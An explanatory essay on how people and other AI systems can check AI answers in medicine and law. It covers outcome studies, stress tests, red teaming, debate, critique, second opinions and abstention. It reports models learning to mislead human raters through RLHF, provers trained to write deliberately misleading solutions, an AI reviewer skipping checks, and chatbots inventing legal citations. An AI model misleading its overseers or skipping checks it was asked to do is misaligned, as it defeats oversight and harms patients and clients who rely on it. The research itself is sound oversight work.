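Testers can recheck the cases where the system's answer differs from the answer key, as OpenAI did with problems that models often failed. This is practical when there are few such cases, but it misses those where the system's answer and the key contain the same error. Shared errors are more likely if the system learned from texts containing the expert's misconception.

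### Evidence from outcomes

Evaluators could check the AI against patients' outcomes instead of experts' opinions. Outcome data could show harm that all the reviewers missed, because whether a patient on a blood thinner was hospitalized for bleeding doesn't depend on which doctor reviewed her prescription renewal.

Harm from rare AI errors is hard to detect because patients also become ill for other reasons. Suppose 1% of patients on a drug go into the hospital within three months when doctors handle their renewals, and an AI system's errors raise this to 1.1%. A study would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to assign patients to the groups at random, or the AI group might be healthier to begin with.

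Outcome data are more useful for large effects, such as whether patients run out of tablets less often. After about three months, Utah had no robust evidence of such benefits because it had postponed most outcome measures to later phases.

### Stress tests on rare cases

With stress tests, testers don't have to wait for unusual patients to turn up. The invented system described earlier is wrong one time in five for patients with a kidney disease that affects one patient in 200. A reviewer checking 250 ordinary renewals would expect to see only one or two such patients. Testers who wrote 20 realistic and varied cases of the disease would have a 99% chance of exposing the fault.

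Testers could do the same for every hard stop on Nolla's list, using hundreds of made-up patients who are pregnant or have another reason not to use a cream. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says independent auditors and academic organizations will stress-test the safeguards of pilots like Nolla's.

These tests can show how a system handles the dangers that testers think of. They don't give its overall error rate unless the testers also know how common each danger is. Made-up patients may also describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones, and testing 1,000 versions of the same patient provides much less evidence than testing 1,000 different patients.

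A related method is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. An outside red team found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system when users tried to manipulate it. The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Both findings could be right, since a patient who answers honestly isn't trying to trick the system.

### Incident reports and gradual withdrawal

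Incident reports can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. Under the rules for pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription. These rules limit the harm from a fault once somebody notices it.

A lack of reports is much weaker evidence than careful checking. If people report only one harmful error in ten, 1,000 renewals without a report are about as informative as 100 carefully checked renewals without a harmful error. The harmful error rate could still be as high as 3%. Doctronic is also required to report harm only if it learns of it.

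About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a physician had approved every renewal, so this record reflects the system and the physicians together. A similar record in the second phase would be better evidence of how safe the system is alone, because patients would receive renewals before anyone had checked them.

Withdrawing doctors gradually makes that step less dangerous. In Doctronic's second phase, a physician who spotted an error afterwards might still be able to phone the patient before she took the first tablet. Nolla's weekly reviews could leave someone using the wrong acne cream for several days, which would usually do no more than irritate the skin. The same delay could be much more serious for a patient on a blood thinner, so the state would have reason to demand more evidence before letting a system renew that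 drug unchecked.

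## Whether a client can tell when the answer is wrong

If no doctor checks a prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, the patient may be the last person who could notice a mistake before she takes the first tablet. People have always relied, as she does, on experts whose work they couldn't judge, so economists and philosophers studied this problem long before AI.

### Services the buyer can't judge

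A shopper can judge clothes by inspecting them before buying and wine by drinking it afterwards, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added a category called credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are a typical example, as are many medical and legal services.

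Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a driver whose broken-down car needs only a small adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the driver can tell only that the car runs again, not that she paid for far more work than it needed.

Clients are better at noticing too little treatment than too much. A patient whose infection gets worse knows something is wrong, but one who takes a needless antibiotic for a cold will probably credit the drug when she recovers. Even too little treatment can go unnoticed for years if the disease has no early symptoms, as is common with high blood pressure.

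Patients who know more may be able to protect themselves from unnecessary treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but the gap could also arise if some of the operations were unnecessary and only informed patients refused them.

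Economists have mostly studied experts who know the right answer and profit from giving a wrong one. Some of the remedies they discuss, such as stopping doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, remove the temptation to cheat. These remedies won't prevent an AI system's mistakes, which usually have nothing to do with cheating. But the client has the same difficulty recognizing a wrong answer in both cases, because a prescription for a needless drug looks the same to her whether it results from a doctor's greed or a software fault.

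### How a novice chooses between experts

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks a modern version of this question. When two experts disagree, how can a novice reasonably decide which to believe? A woman would face this problem if her doctor told her to stop taking a drug and an AI system told her to continue.

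Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a client could use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests, and their track records.

The arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest on claims that only an expert can assess. The novice may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman considers a reasonable sign of expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. A chatbot can answer any objection quickly and fluently even when it is wrong, so its fluency is very weak evidence that it is right.

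Agreement helps only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose adviser X asserts a claim H. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false).

If a second adviser, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply that ratio by

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H is false).

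Suppose a woman thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a chatbot that is right 90% of the time on such questions says it is true. The likelihood ratio for the chatbot's answer is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so she should now be 90% confident. If an equally reliable friend reaches the same conclusion independently, the combined ratio is 81, and her confidence should rise to about 99%. But if the friend just repeats what the same chatbot told him, he would agree whether or not the claim was true. His answer has a ratio of 1, so her confidence should stay at 90%.

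Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The practical warning still seems sound for someone who finds the same advice on five websites, since all five may have copied it from one source.

Appraisals and interests are easier for a client to look up. A regulator's authorization can serve as an appraisal of an AI system, as a medical license does for a doctor, if it covers the task the client needs done. As for interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. For the same reason, a client should be cautious about accuracy figures from the company selling the system.

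Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Even people who can't follow the calculations have reason to trust an astronomer who has correctly predicted many eclipses.

An AI system can have a much longer record than any doctor, because it may have handled the same task thousands of times. A client's own experience adds little to that record. If a system has given her 50 answers and all were right, by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as 6%. With credence goods, whose quality a buyer can't judge even after using them, she can't be sure that all 50 were right, so she has to rely on a record that experts have checked.

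Most of this evidence helps a client choose an adviser but not find that adviser's mistakes. A system that is right 999 times in 1,000 has an excellent track record, but she can't use that record to tell which answer is wrong. To detect the error, she has to judge the answer itself, which is the part of Goldman's problem that novices are worst at.

### Ten medical problems

The Oxford study mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people can use a chatbot's medical advice. In it, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom posed as patients in realistic medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

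Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted health website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

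The participants without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
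| The model, talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came mainly from what participants told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the first message, and in nine of those never mentioned any further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

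Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked about this, but a layperson may not know that it matters.

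The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In another two, a model focused too much on a minor phrase in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

The second drop in the table is better evidence of whether clients can recognize a wrong answer. In about half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, little better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

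Participants had some ability to judge the answers. They tended to be more confident about how urgent the problem was when they were right. One person noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood the symptoms of a kidney stone and guided it to the correct conclusion. Another held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. But one of the participants who had to justify their choices said only that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

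### Would newer models help?

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and AI models have improved a lot since then. The researchers accept that newer models would probably do better on medical tests, but they think it is unclear whether people using them would get better results.

I expect newer models would reduce both drops. A patient doesn't have to volunteer that her headache came on suddenly if the model's questions cover it, and she doesn't have to choose among several recommendations if it gives a single clear one. Doctronic's system already works somewhat like this.

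But these improvements wouldn't necessarily help the client spot errors. If she does better because she follows the system's advice more closely, she will also follow it when it is wrong. At best, her error rate will fall to the system's. A single recommendation may even make errors harder to notice, because she no longer sees the alternatives.

Companies would also need real people to test whether a new model had solved the problem. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with an AI model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and they did well on different scenarios. Medical exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people would do with a model's help. A model could score above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

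The experiment has other limits. The participants weren't ill, and a frightened patient might think less clearly or take more care. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones. The models also chose the wrong course of action almost half the time, so the study can't show how people would respond to a system that is nearly always right.

### Good answers and bad ones

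Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested more directly whether people can tell good medical advice from bad. They took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers sorted these into high and low accuracy. They then showed a selection of the AI's and doctors' answers to 300 people in three experiments.

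In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second, participants didn't know who had written the answers and rated them on several scales.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
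| Participants who judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. Participants also found the AI's answers, whatever their accuracy, easier to understand than the doctors', and they may have taken clear writing as a sign of good medical advice.

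These figures also suggest that clients would be poor reviewers of a very accurate system. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. At those rates, clients checking 100,000 answers from a system that errs once in 1,000 would reject 13 of the 100 wrong answers and 4,995 of the 99,900 right ones, or about 384 right answers for every wrong one. If rejecting an answer only means phoning a clinic, most of the wrongly rejected answers would do little harm, but they would take up a lot of the clinic's time.

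This calculation is only a rough guide. An answer could count as low accuracy because most of the physicians rated it "Maybe", so some of those answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. Glaring errors would presumably be easier to reject. Participants also read a single answer to someone else's question and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

GPT-3 is even older than the models in the Oxford study, but its age matters less here because the experiment tested people's judgment rather than the model's accuracy. Newer systems make fewer errors, but there is no obvious reason a layperson would find the remaining ones easier to spot.

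In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of who had written them. The "doctor" label increased trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. This result is a little more encouraging, because participants may have noticed some difference in quality, even though they still rated the weaker answers highly.

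### Trust in legal advice

Shekar and colleagues cite a study of AI-generated legal advice that found a similar pattern. Humanlike explanations significantly increased people's trust only when the advice was also highly accurate. This suggests that people don't judge by style alone. But trusting accurate advice more on average is much easier than noticing the one piece that is wrong.

A client can struggle to tell that an answer is wrong when every statement in it is true. *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by Julie Villalobos, describes a Californian who asks a chatbot about bankruptcy. The chatbot mentions the small federal exemption that protects some of the value of a person's home, but not California's more generous one. The client may then decide against a bankruptcy that would have helped her, and checking the chatbot's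 statements wouldn't reveal the problem. Villalobos runs a bankruptcy law firm and gives no figures for how often this happens.

Clients may also trust a chatbot over their own lawyer, which is close to the choice Goldman described. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that its tool convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. This is only an allegation, and one case can't show how common such decisions are.

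### What the count of invented citations shows

Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI-invented material can be used to roughly compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Of the 1,492 American decisions, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

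It would be a mistake to conclude that laypeople are worse at catching invented citations. To calculate an error rate, one would need to know how many court filings each group had prepared with AI, and nobody does. Suppose people representing themselves made 100,000 such filings. If lawyers made 50,000, lawyers had the higher rate, at 1.2% compared with 0.9%. If lawyers made 500,000, their rate was only about 0.1%. (These totals are invented.)

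The count also leaves out every error that nobody caught, such as a fake case that neither the judge nor the other side looked up. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Judges and opposing lawyers may also check a layperson's citations more carefully than a law firm's, or less.

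For the same reason, the growth of the database doesn't show that AI systems are getting worse. American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers may be using AI, or courts may have become more alert to the problem.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from American cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. A client can catch invented citations and false quotations by looking up the decisions. The hundreds of lawyers in the database evidently didn't do this, or didn't do it carefully enough, so a careful client can catch errors of these two types that a careless lawyer misses.

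Misdescribed cases and outdated law are harder for a client to catch. A lawyer in Alabama who used a professional research tool relied on a case that a court had since overturned, and people representing themselves in Indiana relied on a repealed law.

Misdescriptions are probably more common than their 26% share of the database suggests. A judge can confirm in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but may not notice that a brief slightly overstates a real one, so the database contains mostly the kinds of error that are easiest to catch.

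### What a client can notice

A client knows some things better than any expert, such as when she moved out of her flat, which tablets she actually takes and whether the pain is on the left or the right. If a system's answer gets one of these facts wrong, she can correct it, as the participant with the kidney stone scenario did. This works best if the system states the facts it is relying on before it gives advice.

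A client can also notice contradictions. One model in the Oxford study told a participant to call part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Participants lived in the United Kingdom, so this advice was obviously wrong. She can look for less obvious contradictions by asking the same question again in a new conversation. If one answer is to rest and the other is to go to a hospital, at least one is wrong, and she should call a doctor. Two matching answers are much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because the system may make the same mistake twice if she leaves out the same symptom both times.

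Some errors soon become obvious from the results, as when a tap still drips after a client follows a chatbot's instructions for fixing it. She can safely learn from such failures if they do little harm and she can try again, which isn't the case with a missed filing deadline or a heart attack.

A client is least able to notice what an answer leaves out, such as the state exemption or the question about the sudden headache. She could ask the system which facts would change its advice and compare them with her own situation. If it replies that a sudden headache would be an emergency, she can supply that fact without knowing why it matters. But she can't tell whether the list is complete, and a system that missed a danger the first time may also leave it off the list.

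## Whether other AI systems can do the checking

A client who can't tell whether an AI system's list of dangers is complete could ask another AI system to look for gaps. This would take minutes and cost her far less than a lawyer or doctor. But the second system has to catch the first one's errors, and when the two disagree, she needs a way to decide between them.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and the client judges. In the case of the tenant who wants her deposit back, one model argues that the landlord must return it and cites the appeals court's decision. The other model has to persuade her that he needn't, so it searches the decision for anything that weakens the claim. It quotes the paragraph saying that the tenant in that case gave her new address over the phone. The client wouldn't have known to look for this paragraph, but she can read it and see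 that her own case is different.

Early results were promising when the debaters had a text to quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a story that the judges couldn't see. The judges answered questions about it more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer.

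Kenton and colleagues (2024) found limits to this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, which used weaker AI models as judges. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. Debaters can settle what happens in a story by quoting it, but a client often needs knowledge that no single passage contains.

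Newer studies have tested debate with more human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and worked better than a single AI adviser. Skeptics of the scientific consensus gained as much as those who accepted it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared debate with a single adviser and with group discussion. Given the result in its title, a client probably can't leave the judging of a debate to a cheaper, weaker model.

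A client of a very accurate system also has good reason to believe it before the debate starts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which the judges knew that the model was usually right. None of the methods tested had an overall advantage, although in one study judges did better on the model's wrong answers if they saw arguments for both sides. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier, more encouraging data and concluded that the human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. Clients usually know less than the model, except about their own circumstances.

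Debate can also turn people against right answers. If it helps a client catch an extra 20% of the errors made by a system that errs once in 1,000 answers, she ends up with fewer mistakes overall only if it leads her to reject fewer than one right answer in 5,000. One side in every debate is arguing against the right answer, and people can be bad at resisting those arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that in debates manipulated to exploit a cognitive bias, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Judges who knew about the bias followed it as often as those who didn't.

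A client would therefore do better to use a debate to find points she can look up, or ask a lawyer about, than to believe whichever side sounds more convincing.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to check, but some common training methods may make answers harder to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. On reading and programming tasks, this training made the model more convincing but not more accurate. People with limited time approved more of its wrong answers than before.

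Prover-verifier training tries to avoid this. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A stronger model, the prover, tries to write solutions that the verifier will accept, some correct and some deliberately wrong. The verifier then trains on the wrong solutions that fooled it. After several rounds, the verifier is harder to fool, and the prover's honest solutions are easier to follow. A client could read these solutions herself or run the verifier on them.

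*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check, and also to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model. As training went on, people with little time became better at checking the honest solutions but worse at catching the deliberately misleading ones. The model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

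The method needs an answer key to identify wrong solutions when training the verifier. School mathematics has one, but for prescription renewals doctors would have to write it, and they often disagree. A verifier trained against one prover may also miss kinds of error that this prover did not produce.

### Critique

A critic is an AI model that lists possible flaws in an answer and leaves the client to decide whether they are real. Checking these flaws is easier than judging the whole answer if the critic gives the exact location of each one.

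In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Clients also find omissions the hardest errors to notice, so AI reviewers may be least likely to catch the errors that clients most need help finding.

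Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter a lot when errors are rare. Suppose a critic catches 71% of a system's errors and wrongly flags 1% of its right answers. If the system gives 100,000 answers and 100 are wrong, the critic will flag 71 wrong answers and 999 right ones. Only about one in 15 flagged answers will actually be wrong, and the client has to work out which.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI criticisms of scientific papers are correct. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the papers' human reviewers and some by three AI models. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79.1% for its worst. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms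 were more often important than the best human reviewer's.

About one AI criticism in six was therefore wrong, even though the reviewers were reading early drafts, which usually have real flaws. A critic reviewing answers that are nearly always right would probably be wrong much more often.

The organizers of the AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI reviews alongside human ones, then surveyed authors and reviewers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But these respondents were researchers who could judge a technical criticism, and most clients can't.

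An AI critique can also make its readers' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny study in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If this happens generally, having several people check an answer will help less when they all read the same critique first.

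Another option is to show the client how the system did its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an AI agent that operates a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart when the agent had added only two.

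The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

### Second opinions from other models

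A client could avoid judging arguments by asking two models the same question and checking whether their answers match. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each err in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of cases. But if the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, at least 0.6% of cases will still have a wrong answer. The table shows what happens over 100,000 questions, assuming that when both models get a question wrong, they always give the same answer.

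| | Both models wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 1,980 |
| Second model repeats 60% of errors | 600 | 800 |

The models agree more often in the second row, so they look more reliable, but 60 times as many errors go unnoticed. When the models disagree, the client still has to find out which is right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%.

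This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, unlike the 60% in the table. If the second model errs on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it repeats only 18% of the first model's errors.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but models from different companies can also share errors. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has said that the models are related. More accurate models also had more similar errors, which may be partly because they get the easy questions right and fail on the same misleading ones. If the trend continues, second opinions from AI systems will become less independent as the systems improve.

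Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a client wouldn't have known which model to believe. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys.

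AI reviewers also overlap more than human ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and counted how often two of them made the same point about the same part of it. The overlap was 20.9% for two AI reviewers, 3.4% for two humans, and 5.1% for an AI and a human, so adding a person to an AI reviewer brings in more new points than adding another AI. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46.3% of the points human reviewers made.

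These results differ from Litvak's, where combining the AI systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, because the opinions were combined differently. A majority vote can throw out a correct answer that only one model gives, whereas a list of everything that any model found keeps it but also gives the client every model's false alarms.

### An AI reviewer that didn't look

A second model can miss an error because it never looks for it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one Claude model review financial briefs written by another. Each brief gave nine figures from three companies' filings, and in one experiment Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. The reviewer could look up any line in the filings and was told to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours.

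No wrong figures got through when Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up seven fewer lines on average and checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts. Nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%) still had a wrong figure after that review.

The reviewer was weighing time as its instructions specified. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check loses 18 minutes on average, while looking up all nine figures takes 27. The reviewer failed because that error rate was false. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

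If a system erred only once in 1,000 cases, the same instructions would make skipping the check look sensible every time. An AI reviewer can therefore behave much like a person with automation bias, but this is easier to fix because a company can program the reviewer to check every figure. When the reviewer made all nine lookups, it caught all 25 planted errors. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with one it caught 32%. These results come from a single reviewer model and a task with exact answers. Checking a diagnosis would be much harder because no filing lists the correct one.

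Groups of AI agents can also fail to act on evidence available to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failures, these figures don't show how often agents catch each other's mistakes. But they suggest that adding agents is not enough unless one is assigned to look for contradictions and can stop the work.

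### Abstention

Abstention, in which the system hands its doubtful cases to an expert, requires the least from the client because she doesn't have to judge anything.

To set the threshold, a company needs answers that experts have already checked. Suppose it has 1,000 of them, along with the system's confidence in each. (These figures are invented.)

| System's confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
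|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 700 | 2 |
| 95% to 99% | 200 | 6 |
| Below 95% | 100 | 12 |

The company wants at most 0.5% of unreviewed answers to be wrong. With a threshold of 95%, clients would get 900 unreviewed answers, of which eight (0.9%) would be wrong. With a threshold of 99%, they would get 700, of which two (0.3%) would be wrong. The company therefore chooses 99% and sends the other 300 cases to an expert. If she gets 2% of them wrong, the total is eight errors instead of 20.

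The system never sent two of those eight errors to the expert, because its confidence in them was high. Raising the threshold further might not help if, for example, the system has no information that a patient has developed an ulcer.

The company should also test its threshold on new cases, because finding only two errors in 700 answers could easily be luck, and the true error rate could be as high as 0.9%.

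In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure with 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each system's threshold and another 375 to test it. They wanted to show that the system and its reviewers together would be right at least 76% of the time.

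GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to review.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of these cases right, but no clinician reviewed them. That assumption may be optimistic for cases that were difficult for the system. Their figures imply that about 16% of the answers Sonnet 5 kept were wrong, and about 22% of those GPT-5.4 kept. Even in the half of cases where each system was most confident, every system got at least 16% wrong.

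In other medical studies, abstention improved accuracy but left it far below 99.9%. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that read orthopedic notes and was right on 71.5% of all cases. When it deferred 27.7% of them, it was right on 84.4% of the rest. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a system that reached 98.6% accuracy on hospital records, but only by answering fewer than one case in 100. A much more accurate system might need to defer far fewer cases.

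A system can refer cases on which several models disagree, instead of relying on its own confidence. The trial of traffic-light ratings for physicians used several models in a similar way. But this method misses errors that the models share. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two AI judges matched merchants to database records and sent 367 doubtful cases to a review queue. Both wrongly decided that another 46 cases had no match, so none of these reached the queue. To find such errors, someone also has to check a sample of the answers that the system accepted.

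### Who checks the checker?

The table compares the methods on the conditions that cause them the most trouble. None is sound in the way a formal proof or Freivalds' test is, because nobody can put a small, known limit on the chance that a given wrong answer will pass.

| Method | What the client must judge | How independent the check is | What still takes an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which argument is right | Weak if neither debater knows the missing fact | Disputed points that she can't look up |
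| Prover-verifier training | A simpler solution, or nothing if she runs the verifier | Unknown for errors outside the training | Writing the answer key |
| Critique | Whether each objection is right | Partial | Technical objections |
| Second opinion | Whether two answers match | Partial, and weaker between accurate models | Settling disagreements |
| Abstention | Nothing | None, if the system rates its own confidence | Referred cases and the threshold |

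Every method in the table also needs someone to measure how often the checker is wrong. Using another AI model for this can bring back shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

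Experts can measure an AI checker's accuracy on a small sample, then have it check the rest. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had more than 65,000 pairs of criticisms to compare, too many to compare by hand. They labeled 164 pairs themselves, measured how often an AI model agreed, and used its error rates to correct its results on all the pairs. On the labeled sample, the model recognized 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others.

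That worked because matching criticisms weren't extremely rare. If a checker with the same error rates examined 1,000 answers from a system that makes one mistake in 1,000, it would report about 33 errors. A company could subtract the expected false alarms only if it knew the false-alarm rate very precisely, which would take many thousands of expert labels.

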